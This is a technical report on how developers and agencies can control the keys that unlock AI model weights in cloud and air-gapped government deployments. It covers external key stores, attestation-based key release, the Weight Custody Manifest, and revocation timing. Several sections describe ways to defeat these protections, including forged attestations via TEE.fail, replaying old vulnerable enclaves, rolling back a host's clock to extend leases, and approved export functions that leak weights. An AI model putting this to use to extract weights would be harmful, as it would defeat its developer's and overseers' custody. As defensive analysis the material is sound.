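AWS expects only a small percentage of customers to use external key stores and thinks the risks to availability exceed the "perceived security benefits" for most customers. One of its product managers compared using one to running "your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS reports that every customer who asked for the feature without a regulatory need eventually settled for a key in the cloud.

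A host has an interest in saying this, though AWS has little to gain on price because it charges the same for a key wherever the customer keeps it. Outsiders also share some of the doubt. Mohit Tiwari, who runs the security company Symmetry Systems, told SC Media that organisations lose data more often because they don't know where it is or have set up access badly than because of who manages the keys. His point concerns ordinary company data. A developer knows exactly where its weights are and has a specific reason to distrust other parties with them, so the security case for outside keys is stronger for weights than for most of what AWS's customers store, although the arrangement is just as fragile.

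As a simpler alternative, AWS suggests importing a key with a very short expiry time. A developer could import the wrapping key for an hour while the servers start, then let it expire. This removes the need for a constantly available connection, but the host has the wrapping key for that hour.

### Google, Microsoft and Oracle

The other large hosts offer the same basic arrangement under different names.

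| Host | Product | Time limit for a request | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | External key store | 250 ms | All regions with AWS's key service, except the two in China |
| Google | Cloud External Key Manager | 150 ms | Most locations with Google's key service |
| Microsoft | External key management for Managed HSM | Not stated in the preview announcement | Public preview in all Azure public regions |
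| Oracle | External KMS | 500 ms to connect, 1 s for an answer | Oracle's public cloud and Alloy, its platform for partner-run clouds |

Google's product works much like AWS's, with an internal and an external layer of encryption. Google Cloud lists Vertex AI, its platform for running models, among the services that accept external keys. Customers can also let Google's key service send the external manager requests to create, rotate or destroy keys. Google can't grant itself this permission. If a customer destroys a key version through Google's service, Google's half is lost and the data becomes unreadable, even if the external manager still has the other half.

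Google Cloud's time limit is stricter than AWS's. *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives it as 150 milliseconds, measured from the Google location where the key entry is, and explains that a slow key manager could otherwise hold up all the other services waiting for its answer. *How External KMS Works* gives the same reason for Oracle's limits, though Oracle retries a request before giving up.

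Google's main addition is a reason code attached to each key request, called a Key Access Justification. The code might show that the customer's own activity caused the request, or that a Google employee needs the data for support, debugging, a backup or an abuse investigation. The external key manager can allow or refuse each request based on its reason. A developer might approve requests to load weights for an agency's users and refuse requests for troubleshooting.

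The stated reason is more informative than a caller's name, but Google supplies it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that the control governs only the step from data at rest to data in use, so it does not cover a model that is already loaded. The customer also has to configure it. In an older release of Thales's manager, the default policy allowed every client and every reason, according to Thales's *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*. An agency that kept that default would have received a record of the reasons but refused none of them. But refusals can prevent Google's staff from providing services the customer has paid for, as Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns.

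Microsoft's version is the newest. In *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, Microsoft says that its Managed HSM service forwards requests over a mutual TLS connection to hardware the customer owns. Customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for access. Microsoft says the feature is for satisfying rules about where keys must be, "not increasing baseline security".

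Neither Microsoft's announcement nor Oracle's overview describes a second layer of encryption like the ones at AWS and Google. If there isn't one, the external manager produces a readable data key when it answers a request. Whoever runs the manager might then be able to record data keys and, if they also obtained the encrypted weights, decrypt them.

Availability in government regions is harder to establish than the table suggests. AWS is the clearest case. Its endpoint list shows the key service running in GovCloud, and its instructions for external key stores include a technical exception for that region. AWS doesn't name the Secret and Top Secret regions there. Google offers access justifications only through Assured Workloads, its product for applying regulatory controls, and an outside key manager can enforce them only in some of the "sovereign" packages, so an agency has to check its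 own package. Microsoft's preview covers "public regions", and the announcement doesn't mention Azure Government, which is a separate cloud. Oracle's overview doesn't mention government regions either.

### What an outside key does for stored weights

If someone outside the cloud host holds the wrapping key, even the host's most senior staff can't open a stored copy of the weights without sending the holder a request, which the holder can see and reject. The host also can't surrender a key it has never had, although a government may be able to demand it from the holder.

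Once the holder approves a request, however, the data key and then the weights sit in readable form on the host's server. If the host keeps a copy of the data key, it can decrypt the stored files again without asking the holder. Unless something else protects the server, the outside key gives much stronger protection to a copy that has never been loaded than to one that has been running for months.

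It also matters who encrypts the files, for the same reason. In the normal AWS procedure, the key service generates a data key and sends a readable copy to the storage service, which encrypts the file and then destroys that copy. During encryption, the host has both the readable weights and the key to them, wherever the wrapping key is kept. AWS allows developers to avoid this by encrypting the weights before upload and using the external key only to wrap the data keys. The data keys still pass through AWS's key service, which has to add the inner layer of encryption, but the host's storage never receives readable weights.

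Moving an agency's customer-managed key out of AWS changes who holds it, but doesn't extend it to Bedrock's base models.

### Where the manager sits: developer, agency or third company

If the developer runs the key manager, it regains much of the control it gives up when it hands its weights to a host, because it can see each load and refuse the next one. AWS's products could in principle support this. The developer would create the external key store in its own AWS account and write a key policy that lets the account running the model use the key. The developer and the host would have to negotiate privately over whether a service like Bedrock could depend on the developer's key manager.

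The agency would then need the developer's permission every time a server started, and the developer's equipment would have to be working. The developer's log would also show when new servers were starting and through which account, so the developer's staff might infer from a sudden burst of requests that an operation was under way. An intelligence agency could reasonably object to that even if it trusted the developer never to refuse permission.

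An agency that runs the manager itself avoids both problems. It can stop the host from loading a stored copy, for instance after a breach at the host, but it can't force the host to load one, because the host still controls the servers and the inner layer of encryption. Running the manager needn't expose the weights to the agency. With double encryption, the manager handles only data keys that are still encrypted, and it never receives the weight files. However, the developer loses the power to refuse loads, since the agency can keep approving them after the developer has asked it to stop.

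AWS also allows a mix of these two placements. One AWS account can hold the external key store while another owns the private network link to the proxy, but the link's owner must give the first account permission to use it. If an agency owned the key store and wrote the key's policy while the developer ran the key manager and owned the link, either could block the weights from loading.

A third company could run the manager for either of them. Fortanix, for example, sells one as a hosted service and reports delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds from locations in the continental United States, well within AWS's limit. Google Cloud has a version in which a "trusted sovereign partner" creates and manages the keys. The customer then does not have to run specialised equipment around the clock.

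Having an outside company host the key manager doesn't by itself make control of the key neutral. A hosting company normally follows its customer's instructions, so if Fortanix ran a key manager for a developer, the developer would control it for most purposes. To be neutral, the company would need a contract with both sides that says when it must release the key and when it must refuse. It would also need staff with security clearances if the model were used for classified work, and its employees would become another group that somebody could bribe or deceive.

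For Gemini in Google's cloud, the choice is narrower, because a manager run by the developer would be a manager run by the host.

### Behind an air gap

An air-gapped region can't reach a proxy at the developer's headquarters, so the external key manager has to be inside the same boundary. An agency could run it outside the host's building, in its own secure data centre on the same classified network, and the host still wouldn't hold the wrapping key.

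Hold-your-own-key gives an agency much the same control behind an air gap as it does elsewhere, but it gives a developer much less. The developer could install a sealed HSM on the classified site and employ cleared staff to administer it, but the government would control the doors, power and network, and would decide whether those staff could enter. The developer's headquarters couldn't monitor the log in real time or disable the key remotely. It would have to rely on an employee on site to disable the key, and that employee might not be free to explain what the model was being used for.

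A good HSM would still stop the agency from copying the key, but not from using it in ways the device's rules already allowed. If the government barred the developer's employee from the site and left the HSM running, servers could keep loading the model. The developer would still own the device holding the key, but couldn't stop the key from being used. To have an effective veto there, it would need a device that stops releasing keys unless someone from the developer regularly renews permission.

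### Government rules that favour agency-held keys

Agencies have regulatory reasons to want their own keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision. Under control SC-12(6), an organisation must maintain physical control of cryptographic keys when an external provider encrypts its stored information. A customer-managed key in the host's HSM doesn't obviously satisfy this, because the customer controls the permissions but the host has the hardware. An external key manager in the agency's building satisfies it. The control is an optional enhancement outside NIST's standard baselines, so it applies only where an agency selects it or a contract requires it.

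The FBI's CJIS Security Policy covers criminal justice information, such as fingerprints and criminal records, and the companies that handle it for police forces. It requires background screening for people with unescorted access to unencrypted criminal justice information. An agency that keeps the keys from the host's staff can argue that the staff have no such access to the stored files. That argument is weaker for files that the host decrypts for processing, including any that an AI model reads. The FBI revises the policy often, so an agency should check the edition that its contract names.

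Both rules protect information that an agency has entrusted to someone else, and neither was written with a supplier's model in mind. An agency can comply by holding the keys to its prompts, documents and stored answers, even if another party holds the key to the weights. If anything, the reasoning behind SC-12(6) supports the developer's claim to the weights key, because the weights are the developer's information and the host is the external provider storing them.

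## Releasing keys only to approved hardware and software

A developer using an external key store still relies on the host to identify the machine requesting the key, and the store doesn't protect the weights once they are loaded. With attestation, the developer releases the key only to a machine whose hardware has signed evidence of what it is running. That hardware also provides a protected environment, which keeps the host's staff out of the memory that holds the weights.

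In principle, this lets a developer put its weights on machines it doesn't control, including those in an agency's own building. NVIDIA, which makes AI accelerators, offers its version to frontier developers for this purpose. NVIDIA also tells those developers' customers that running the model themselves would make the cost of heavy use easier to predict.

### How a server gets the data key

A protected environment can cover one program or a whole virtual machine. It disables debugging tools that could monitor the workload. A key broker is a program that checks the environment's attestation and decides whether to release a key. It can be part of a key service or sit in front of one.

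Suppose a server in the host's data centre needs the 20 data keys for the terabyte of weights in the earlier example:

1. The host starts the workload, the program that will load and run the model, in a protected environment. The hardware records a measurement of the software as it starts.
2. The workload generates a pair of transport keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it, and the private key stays in protected memory.
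3. The workload contacts the broker, which replies with a single-use challenge, in effect a random number.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key. If the policy requires it, the accelerator supplies signed evidence too.
5. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the signing keys, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the key-release policy lists the measurements. If anything doesn't match, it releases nothing.
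6. The key service unwraps the data keys, and the broker encrypts them with the public transport key and sends them back.
7. The workload opens the data keys in protected memory and decrypts the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic described the core of this procedure in 2025. The Weight Custody Manifest, a 2026 standard described below, includes the single-use challenge, which prevents the host from recording an approved server's evidence and replaying it later from a server it has tampered with.

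The transport key also prevents the host from using another server's evidence to obtain a key. The host could pass the broker's challenge to an approved server and forward that server's evidence as its own. The broker would accept the evidence, but only the approved server could decrypt the reply. This protection is essential because the host carries the traffic. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program has no direct network connection and reaches the key service through programs that the host runs.

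### What the hardware measures

A measurement is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file in such a way that changing one byte gives a completely different number. A server starts in stages, each of which loads the next, and a security chip can combine their measurements into one value:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement of the next stage)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The server records each stage before running it, so malicious software in a later stage can't erase its own record. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. The developer calculates the value that its approved software should produce and puts it in the key-release policy.

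This complicates routine updates. A harmless security patch changes the value just as a malicious edit does, so somebody has to approve the new value before a patched server can load the model. Hosts patch their systems frequently, so they would need to agree with whoever maintains the policy on how quickly to approve each patch.

The quality of the evidence also depends on who makes the hardware that signs it. Intel and AMD sell processors with protected environments to many hosts, so a developer can check the chip maker's signature without relying on the host's. AWS has its own Nitro System, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the host must guarantee the integrity of the hardware that signs the evidence. A developer using Nitro therefore depends on AWS for evidence about machines that AWS runs.

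### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture gives companies a plan for implementing this procedure. One version uses virtual machines, and a parallel version is for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the Kubernetes version runs each group of programs in its own small virtual machine and uses an external broker to release the model's key.

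For a government buyer, the most useful part of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is a table of what each party must do properly and what the system should keep from that party. The second column of the condensed version below applies NVIDIA's roles to a government cloud.

| NVIDIA's role | In a government cloud | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operating logs |
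| Enterprise data owner | Agency | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may keep | Readable weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | Cloud host, or the agency in its own building | Keeping the machines available and launching the workload correctly | Readable weights, model keys or the workload's memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | A supplier such as Fortanix | Accurate measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Live model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
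| Application developer | Agency or contractor | The application's behaviour, access rules and logs | Model keys or readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Open to negotiation | Enforcing the policy and recording releases | Administering the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Agency staff | Sending permitted inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

NVIDIA concludes that the model provider controls the keys, which is true if the developer runs the key-release authority or can dictate what it does. But NVIDIA lists this authority in a separate row of the table because someone other than the developer can run it. The authority maintains the list of approved measurements and configures the key service. If the cloud host also ran the authority, it could approve its own software and release the key to it, which would remove much of the separation of roles shown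 in the table.

The protections cover a host administrator who tries to read the workload's memory, a thief who copies the disks, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA also lists what the architecture does not protect against:

- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider
- vulnerable code in the program that runs the model
- an application that logs prompts or answers
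- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels and physical attacks
- a host that cuts the power, blocks the network or refuses to start the machine

Agencies should pay particular attention to the risk of a malicious software image. The developer supplies the software inside the protected environment, where the agency's prompts are readable, and the host can't see what that software does. NVIDIA suggests that the parties can agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy instead of giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit. A classified deployment presumably needs at least one of these.

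### Anthropic's smaller trusted program

A paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic proposes a stricter standard for source code than NVIDIA's. The protected program's code would be available to every party for audit, because the program handles both the developer's weights and the agency's prompts.

Reading the code isn't enough if one party builds the program alone, since that party could add something during the build. The paper's main solution is a reproducible build, a process that produces the same file every time. One party publishes the finished program, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. This only works if every stage is reproducible, including the packaging at the end. If a stage isn't reproducible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can use a program that a third party has built and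 checked.

A developer might not want to publish the software that runs its best model, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid much of this problem by keeping the protected program small and generic. The program decrypts a model, loads it and passes inputs to it. Publishing it reveals little because it contains none of the developer's secrets, and it shouldn't need to change often because it can load many different models.

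Anthropic has described how it would build such a program for its own servers. Most of the inference software would run outside the protected part, where engineers could change it frequently without weakening the protection of the weights. The small loader would run in a separate virtual machine and appear to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". It would accept only programs signed by a secure build server meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed each one.

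The key-release policy therefore doesn't have to cover all the inference software. But an agency that audited the loader would still depend on Anthropic's review of the programs the loader accepts. Whoever controls the signing key on the build server can approve new programs without changing the loader's measurement.

Anthropic has also considered putting more safeguards in the loader. The loader could limit how fast data leaves a server that holds readable weights, or require a signature from a safety classifier before the model runs. The classifier requirement would extend the developer's control from loading the model to each use of it, which an agency might refuse. In June 2025, Anthropic described all of this as early research and said it was too soon to predict specific products.

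#### Three places for the key service

The paper also compares three places where the developer could put the key service. The most convenient is the developer's own account with the host, because the host's key service may already support attestation rules. But the host has physical and network access to that service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. Attestation there therefore protects the weights much better against a thief who steals an ordinary password than against the host.

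If a developer runs the key service on its own machine, the host has no part in that decision. The developer then has to protect the keys, secure the connection and check attestation documents correctly, which the paper describes as a challenging engineering task. An error in the signature check could let an attacker replace the approved program with a malicious one.

The developer can also run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the two highest security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, effectively require this. Those levels are meant to protect models with dangerous capabilities from attackers that include the most capable states. Such a service is difficult to build, partly because some protected environments have no permanent storage. One solution is to keep the key in the encrypted memory of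 a machine meant to run continuously, but the key is lost if that machine shuts down.

RAND's endorsement of confidential computing isn't independent of the paper's, since Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker who gained permission to decrypt would then usually be unable to reach the service. Agencies that need new servers at short notice may find this hard to accept.

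### Accelerator support and cost

The accelerators need protection as well as the main processor, because the weights have to reach them. Some accelerators have their own protected mode, with encrypted transfers and signed evidence. With others, the protected program on the processor has to send data over an unencrypted connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method isn't completely secure, even when the hardware prevents other programs from using the accelerator.

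NVIDIA supports the protected mode on its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. Its *Reference Implementations* describes a configuration tested on RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell servers, with AMD processors and Fortanix software for attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology on Blackwell accelerators to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. This is NVIDIA's description of its own customers, but it suggests that at least one frontier developer is willing to put weights in facilities it doesn't run.

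Large models need several accelerators, which exchange data over links between them. The 2025 paper excluded the security of these links from its scope. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, announced in October 2026 that it plans to extend NVIDIA's protection across processors, accelerators and the links between them, including on NVIDIA's new HGX Rubin NVL8 machines. It expects those machines in the last quarter of 2026 and plans to start with selected customers' servers without a virtualisation layer. A developer with a trillion-parameter model should check that the protection covers every link its model uses.

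How much encryption slows the system depends largely on how much data the hardware has to encrypt in transit. The whole terabyte of weights crosses from the processor to the accelerators when the model loads, while a prompt of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Encryption between processor and accelerator should therefore slow loading more than answering, although traffic between accelerators is much heavier and could change this. An agency should have its supplier measure loading time and answering speed with protection on and off, using the model and number of accelerators it will actually run.

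### The Weight Custody Manifest

Besides the systems that NVIDIA and Anthropic describe, a developer and an agency need a way to record the conditions they have agreed on for releasing keys. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a proposed open format for this. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a developer preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes OPAQUE's Chief Platform Officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

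A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The builder (usually the developer) and the custodian, which operates the key-release service, both sign this policy. In a government cloud, the custodian could be the host, the agency or another company.

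Siddique explains the release check in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The check follows the procedure described above, but the broker also stores the identity of the manifest it will accept. Without this, an attacker could write a new manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it to the broker, and the signatures would be mathematically valid despite coming from the wrong people.

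WCM also includes an authorization lease that applies after the key is released. The workload must renew its permission at an interval that the parties choose. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. A shorter interval lets someone withdraw permission sooner, but a broken broker also stops the model sooner.

The broker can't enforce this on the server, so it depends on the approved program to stop when it should. Siddique writes that implementers have to connect the renewal rule to the software that serves the model and provide a suitable source of time. If the program relied on the host's clock, the host could set the clock back and extend the lease. He also warns that a Python program marking itself as expired doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

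The program's duty to stop answering questions matters more than its duty to wipe the key, because a program that wiped the key but kept answering from the weights already loaded would defeat the purpose of the lease.

#### What OPAQUE's tests showed

WCM's public test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The cases cover the manifest's signatures, the release check, custody while the model runs, and the tracking of models derived from the original. The reference software passed all 91. The tests use artificial certificates instead of real ones from chip makers and skip the cryptographic checks on accelerators, so they show only that the software follows its rules when it receives the expected kinds of input.

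The public demonstration is simpler, running the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, which used no model or protected environment, the broker released the key when the measurement was on the approved list and withheld it when the measurement had changed.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. It reports that two independent builds of its toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files. The matching builds are evidence that nobody altered the toolkit between source code and release, but they don't show that the source code is secure.

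Nearly all of this comes from OPAQUE, which would benefit if the standard succeeded. Siddique works there, and the company joined the Agentic AI Foundation in July (OPAQUE, 2026), two months before the foundation published his article. He is fairly candid about the limits, describing the 91 cases as a self-test, not independent certification. The hardware results deserve more caution until somebody outside the company repeats them. WCM hasn't reached version 1.0, so for now it may be most useful to an agency as a list of terms to settle with the developer.

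### Control moves to whoever approves the software

Under attestation, a person can read the weights without having a key or any access to the server. Anthropic writes that the decision about which environment to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver", but in practice several people can influence it.

Anyone who can edit the key-release policy can add the measurement of a program that copies the weights to a disk. The hardware will then correctly attest that this program is running, and the broker will send it the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn against approving a program in debug mode, because an outsider could watch it handle the weights.

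Weights or keys may leak without anyone editing the policy if the approved program has a function that exports them. Siddique writes that an attested application "with an approved export function still has that function". A developer might include such a function for backups or troubleshooting and forget about it. The program's measurement would still be correct, so the broker would release the keys. Somebody has to read the program and look for every way that weights or keys could leave it.

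Old versions cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in its loader and issues a new version, but leaves the old measurement on the approved list. An attacker who controls the host's machines can start the old version, wait for it to receive the key, and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The developer can prevent it by promptly removing the old measurement, but any agency server still using the old version will then fail to reload the model. The developer will probably want to remove the measurement the same day, while the agency may want several weeks to test the new version.

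Whoever runs the broker has the most direct control. Joint signing under WCM prevents the developer or the custodian from presenting a changed policy as jointly agreed, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest custodian from modifying the broker to ignore the policy. If the broker or its key service holds the wrapping key in a form the custodian can use, the custodian could unwrap the data keys without any attestation.

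Attestation therefore leaves open who should hold the key. If the developer runs the broker, it can reject new loads much as it could with an external key store, but with far better evidence about the machine. If the agency runs the broker, it can keep its model available but might be able to approve software that extracts the weights. If the host runs it, the developer must again rely on the host's internal rules.

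A broker in an air-gapped region also needs local copies of the chip makers' certificates and lists of revoked keys, and somebody must bring in updates to those lists. A broker with an old list could accept a signing key that the manufacturer revoked months ago.

### Physical attacks on protected environments

Even a carefully run broker depends on the hardware to keep its signing keys secret. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server defeat this protection. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, disclosed in October, affected newer memory and recent protected environments from Intel and AMD.

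*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the TEE.fail attack as cheap and uncomplicated. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which rules out most criminals working over the internet. But attestation is supposed to protect the weights from cloud hosts and from agencies that run the model in their own buildings, and both already have this access and control.

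The attack undermined both secrecy and attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A broker with a strict list of approved measurements would reject these, but an attacker who can forge the signature could include approved ones instead. The broker would then send the data key to a machine with no effective protection. The researchers also showed that the attack breaks NVIDIA's accelerator attestation, which relies on the processor's protected environment.

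Checking more signatures doesn't protect against a stolen signing key. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the authorised hardware or the thief made it. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would try to hide it. A broker could also restrict releases to a list of known machines, which would stop a forged attestation from any other machine but not from one on the list.

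Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD did not plan to provide mitigations and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. According to the forum post, Intel can't fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code.

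For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for protected environments that resist physical attacks, which current hardware doesn't provide. Until chip makers offer them, a developer needs guards, locked cages, cameras and inspections, and in most government clouds it has to rely on the host or the government to supply these. That may be acceptable if the developer is worried about theft by outsiders or a few dishonest technicians. If it wants protection from the organisation that runs the building, it needs its own people there, or seals and sensors that the organisation can't defeat unnoticed.

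## What revoking a key stops and what keeps running

A developer or an agency may need to withdraw access to the data keys, for example because somebody has stolen an administrator's password or a contract has ended. Revoking the key can mean removing one party's permission to use it, disabling it for everyone, disconnecting an external key store, or destroying the key. All four block new requests to unwrap a data key, but none by itself stops a server that has already loaded the model.

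### Four ways to revoke access

Removing one party's permission is the narrowest form of revocation. On AWS, the key's owner can revoke the grant that lets a service use the key. This usually takes effect in less than a few seconds but can take several minutes to spread through the key service, according to AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants*. If a policy identifies keys by their tags or aliases, changes to those tags or aliases may take up to five minutes to affect permissions. Permission changes on Google's service take effect within seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Enable and disable key versions*.

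An AWS grant can also name a party that may "retire" it, even one with a different AWS account. A developer could use this to let an agency end the host's access to a key without letting the agency use the key or edit its policy. The developer would then have to issue a new grant before the host could load the model again.

Disabling a key blocks everyone from using it. On AWS, this takes effect after the same short delay, as AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* explains. Google's service is a little slower. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says that a disabled key version typically stays usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Enabling it again takes effect immediately.

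Customers can enable or disable the keys they manage, but not keys that AWS manages or owns, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*. If an AWS-owned key encrypts the base models on Bedrock, as seems likely, neither the developer nor the agency can disable it.

Disconnecting an external key store blocks every key in that store. The account that owns the store can disconnect it through AWS, or whoever runs the proxy can turn the proxy off. Turning off the proxy doesn't depend on a change spreading through AWS, because a request can't succeed without a response from the proxy. A developer that serves several agencies needs a separate store for each one if it wants to disconnect them separately. AWS allows 10 custom key stores per account in each region, so a developer serving more than 10 agencies in a region would need more than one account.

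Destroying a key is the only one of the four that eventually becomes permanent. Hosts normally impose a waiting period first to protect against mistakes.

| Act | Who can order it | When new requests fail | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one party's permission | The key's administrator, or on AWS a party named in the grant | AWS: usually within a few seconds, sometimes several minutes; Google: seconds | Yes, by granting permission again |
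| Disable the key | The key's administrator | AWS: usually within a few seconds, sometimes several minutes; Google: usually within a minute, exceptionally several hours | Yes, by enabling it |
| Disconnect an external key store | The store's owner, or whoever runs the proxy or key manager | As soon as the proxy stops answering; AWS gives no separate figure for a disconnection it carries out | Yes, if the external key still exists |
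| Destroy the key | The key's administrator | AWS: when the waiting period starts, with the usual short delay | Only before final deletion, and only if the host allows it |

### What happens after a key is disabled at noon

Suppose an administrator disables the wrapping key for the terabyte of weights while some servers already have the model loaded and others are just starting.

For the first few seconds or minutes after the key is disabled, a new server may still get its data keys. If an operator restarts the running servers immediately, a server could restart before the change has spread, unwrap its data keys and load the model again. It would then no longer need the key service. It is safer to restart the servers only after a test request fails.

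Once the change has spread, new loads fail. Whether a server that is partway through loading can finish depends on when its software unwraps its data keys. If it unwrapped all 20 at the start, it can decrypt the remaining chunks. If it unwraps each key as it reaches the matching chunk, the load fails at the next chunk, at most about five seconds later at the earlier rate of 10 gigabytes per second.

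Some services also temporarily cache readable data keys to avoid repeated requests. AWS says these cached keys continue to work until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. It calls the caching brief but gives no figure on that page. In *Caching for deleted keys*, a customer on AWS's question forum quotes a range of 5 minutes to 24 hours without giving a source. The only reply repeats the range and adds that AWS doesn't publish times for its main computing and storage services. An agency or developer that needs a firm number should get one from the host in writing.

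Encrypted disks can keep working for much longer. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a disk attached to a virtual server. When the customer attaches the disk, AWS unwraps its data key and puts the unwrapped key in the machine's Nitro hardware, which encrypts and decrypts everything that passes between the server and the disk. Disabling the wrapping key has no immediate effect on the attached disk. When the customer detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails if the wrapping key is still disabled.

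If the disk's encryption is the only protection for the weights on it, a program serving the model can crash after the key is revoked, restart, and read the weights from the attached disk without contacting the key service. To make the revocation effective, somebody has to stop the program and detach the disk.

Once a server has loaded the weights into its accelerators' memory, it no longer needs the data keys or the disk. It can keep answering requests until somebody restarts it or unloads the model, which might be months later. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* ends when the service starts accepting requests and has no later step that requires the workload to be authorized again.

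In the revocation test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model provider disables the key, and decryption must then fail while the service is starting. This test is useful, but an installation could pass it and still serve a revoked model indefinitely if nobody restarted the server. A developer concerned about this should also disable the key while the model is answering questions and time how long the model takes to stop responding.

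Other kinds of software react faster. Camunda, which sells software for automating business processes, lets customers of its hosted service supply their own AWS key. According to Camunda's *Key state behavior*, if a customer disables the key, their cluster becomes inaccessible and may freeze. The effect of disabling a key depends on how the software using it was built, so a buyer can't infer it from the key service alone.

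Without such software, the quickest way to stop a running model is to power off the server or cut its network connection. Only the host can do that, or the agency if the servers are in its own building, so a developer that has disabled its key still has to ask one of them.

### How an authorization lease sets a deadline

An authorization lease, such as the one in the Weight Custody Manifest, requires a running server to stop answering unless it renews its permission by a deadline. A developer could build such a lease into any program that serves its model, and could have the program erase the weights as well as the key.

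The rule is short. A server may answer as long as

current time ≤ last renewal + lease length + tolerance.

Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a small project's design for expiring permissions, uses a condition of this form. The tolerance is a little extra time, which could allow for slight differences between clocks. It is zero in the following example.

A server with a 24-hour lease renews it at 09:00 on Monday, and the administrator disables the key at noon. The server may keep serving for another 21 hours because its lease is valid until 09:00 on Tuesday. When it tries to renew, the broker denies the request and the server stops. An identical server without a lease runs until its next restart.

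Some servers may take longer than 21 hours to stop. One that renewed its lease at 11:59 on Monday may serve until 11:59 on Tuesday, and one that renewed during the minute or so before the change took effect may last slightly longer. The longest wait is the length of the lease plus the delay in blocking renewals and any tolerance.

Renewing more often delays the effect of a revocation unless the developer also shortens the lease. If a thousand servers each renew a 24-hour lease once a day, at times spread evenly around the clock, about 42 of them stop every hour after a revocation at noon on Monday, and half are still running at midnight. If they renewed the same lease every hour, all of them would have renewed between 11:00 and noon and would keep running until at least 11:00 on Tuesday. However, frequent renewal gives the servers more time to survive a fault in the broker.

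The example also assumes that disabling the key blocks renewals, which isn't automatic. A broker could confirm from a server's attestation that it is still running approved software, then renew the lease without contacting the key service. Disabling the wrapping key would then stop new loads, but existing servers could keep renewing their leases indefinitely. The developer can prevent this by having the broker check the key's state before each renewal, or by requiring the server to unwrap something with the key each time.

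All these deadlines assume that the serving software enforces the lease and has a clock that the host can't change. Measuring elapsed time inside a virtual machine may not help, since a host that can pause the machine might also pause its count. A lease also has no effect on weights that someone has already copied to another machine, because the software there won't check for one.

### Destroying a key to erase the weights

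A customer that wants its weights removed from a cloud can't easily check that the host has deleted every copy, including backups. NSA and CISA point out that cloud storage services don't always erase the data. They may instead rely on cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the keys so that nobody can read the encrypted data that remains. In the running example, the developer would destroy one wrapping key. This would make the 20 wrapped data keys useless and every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including forgotten ones.

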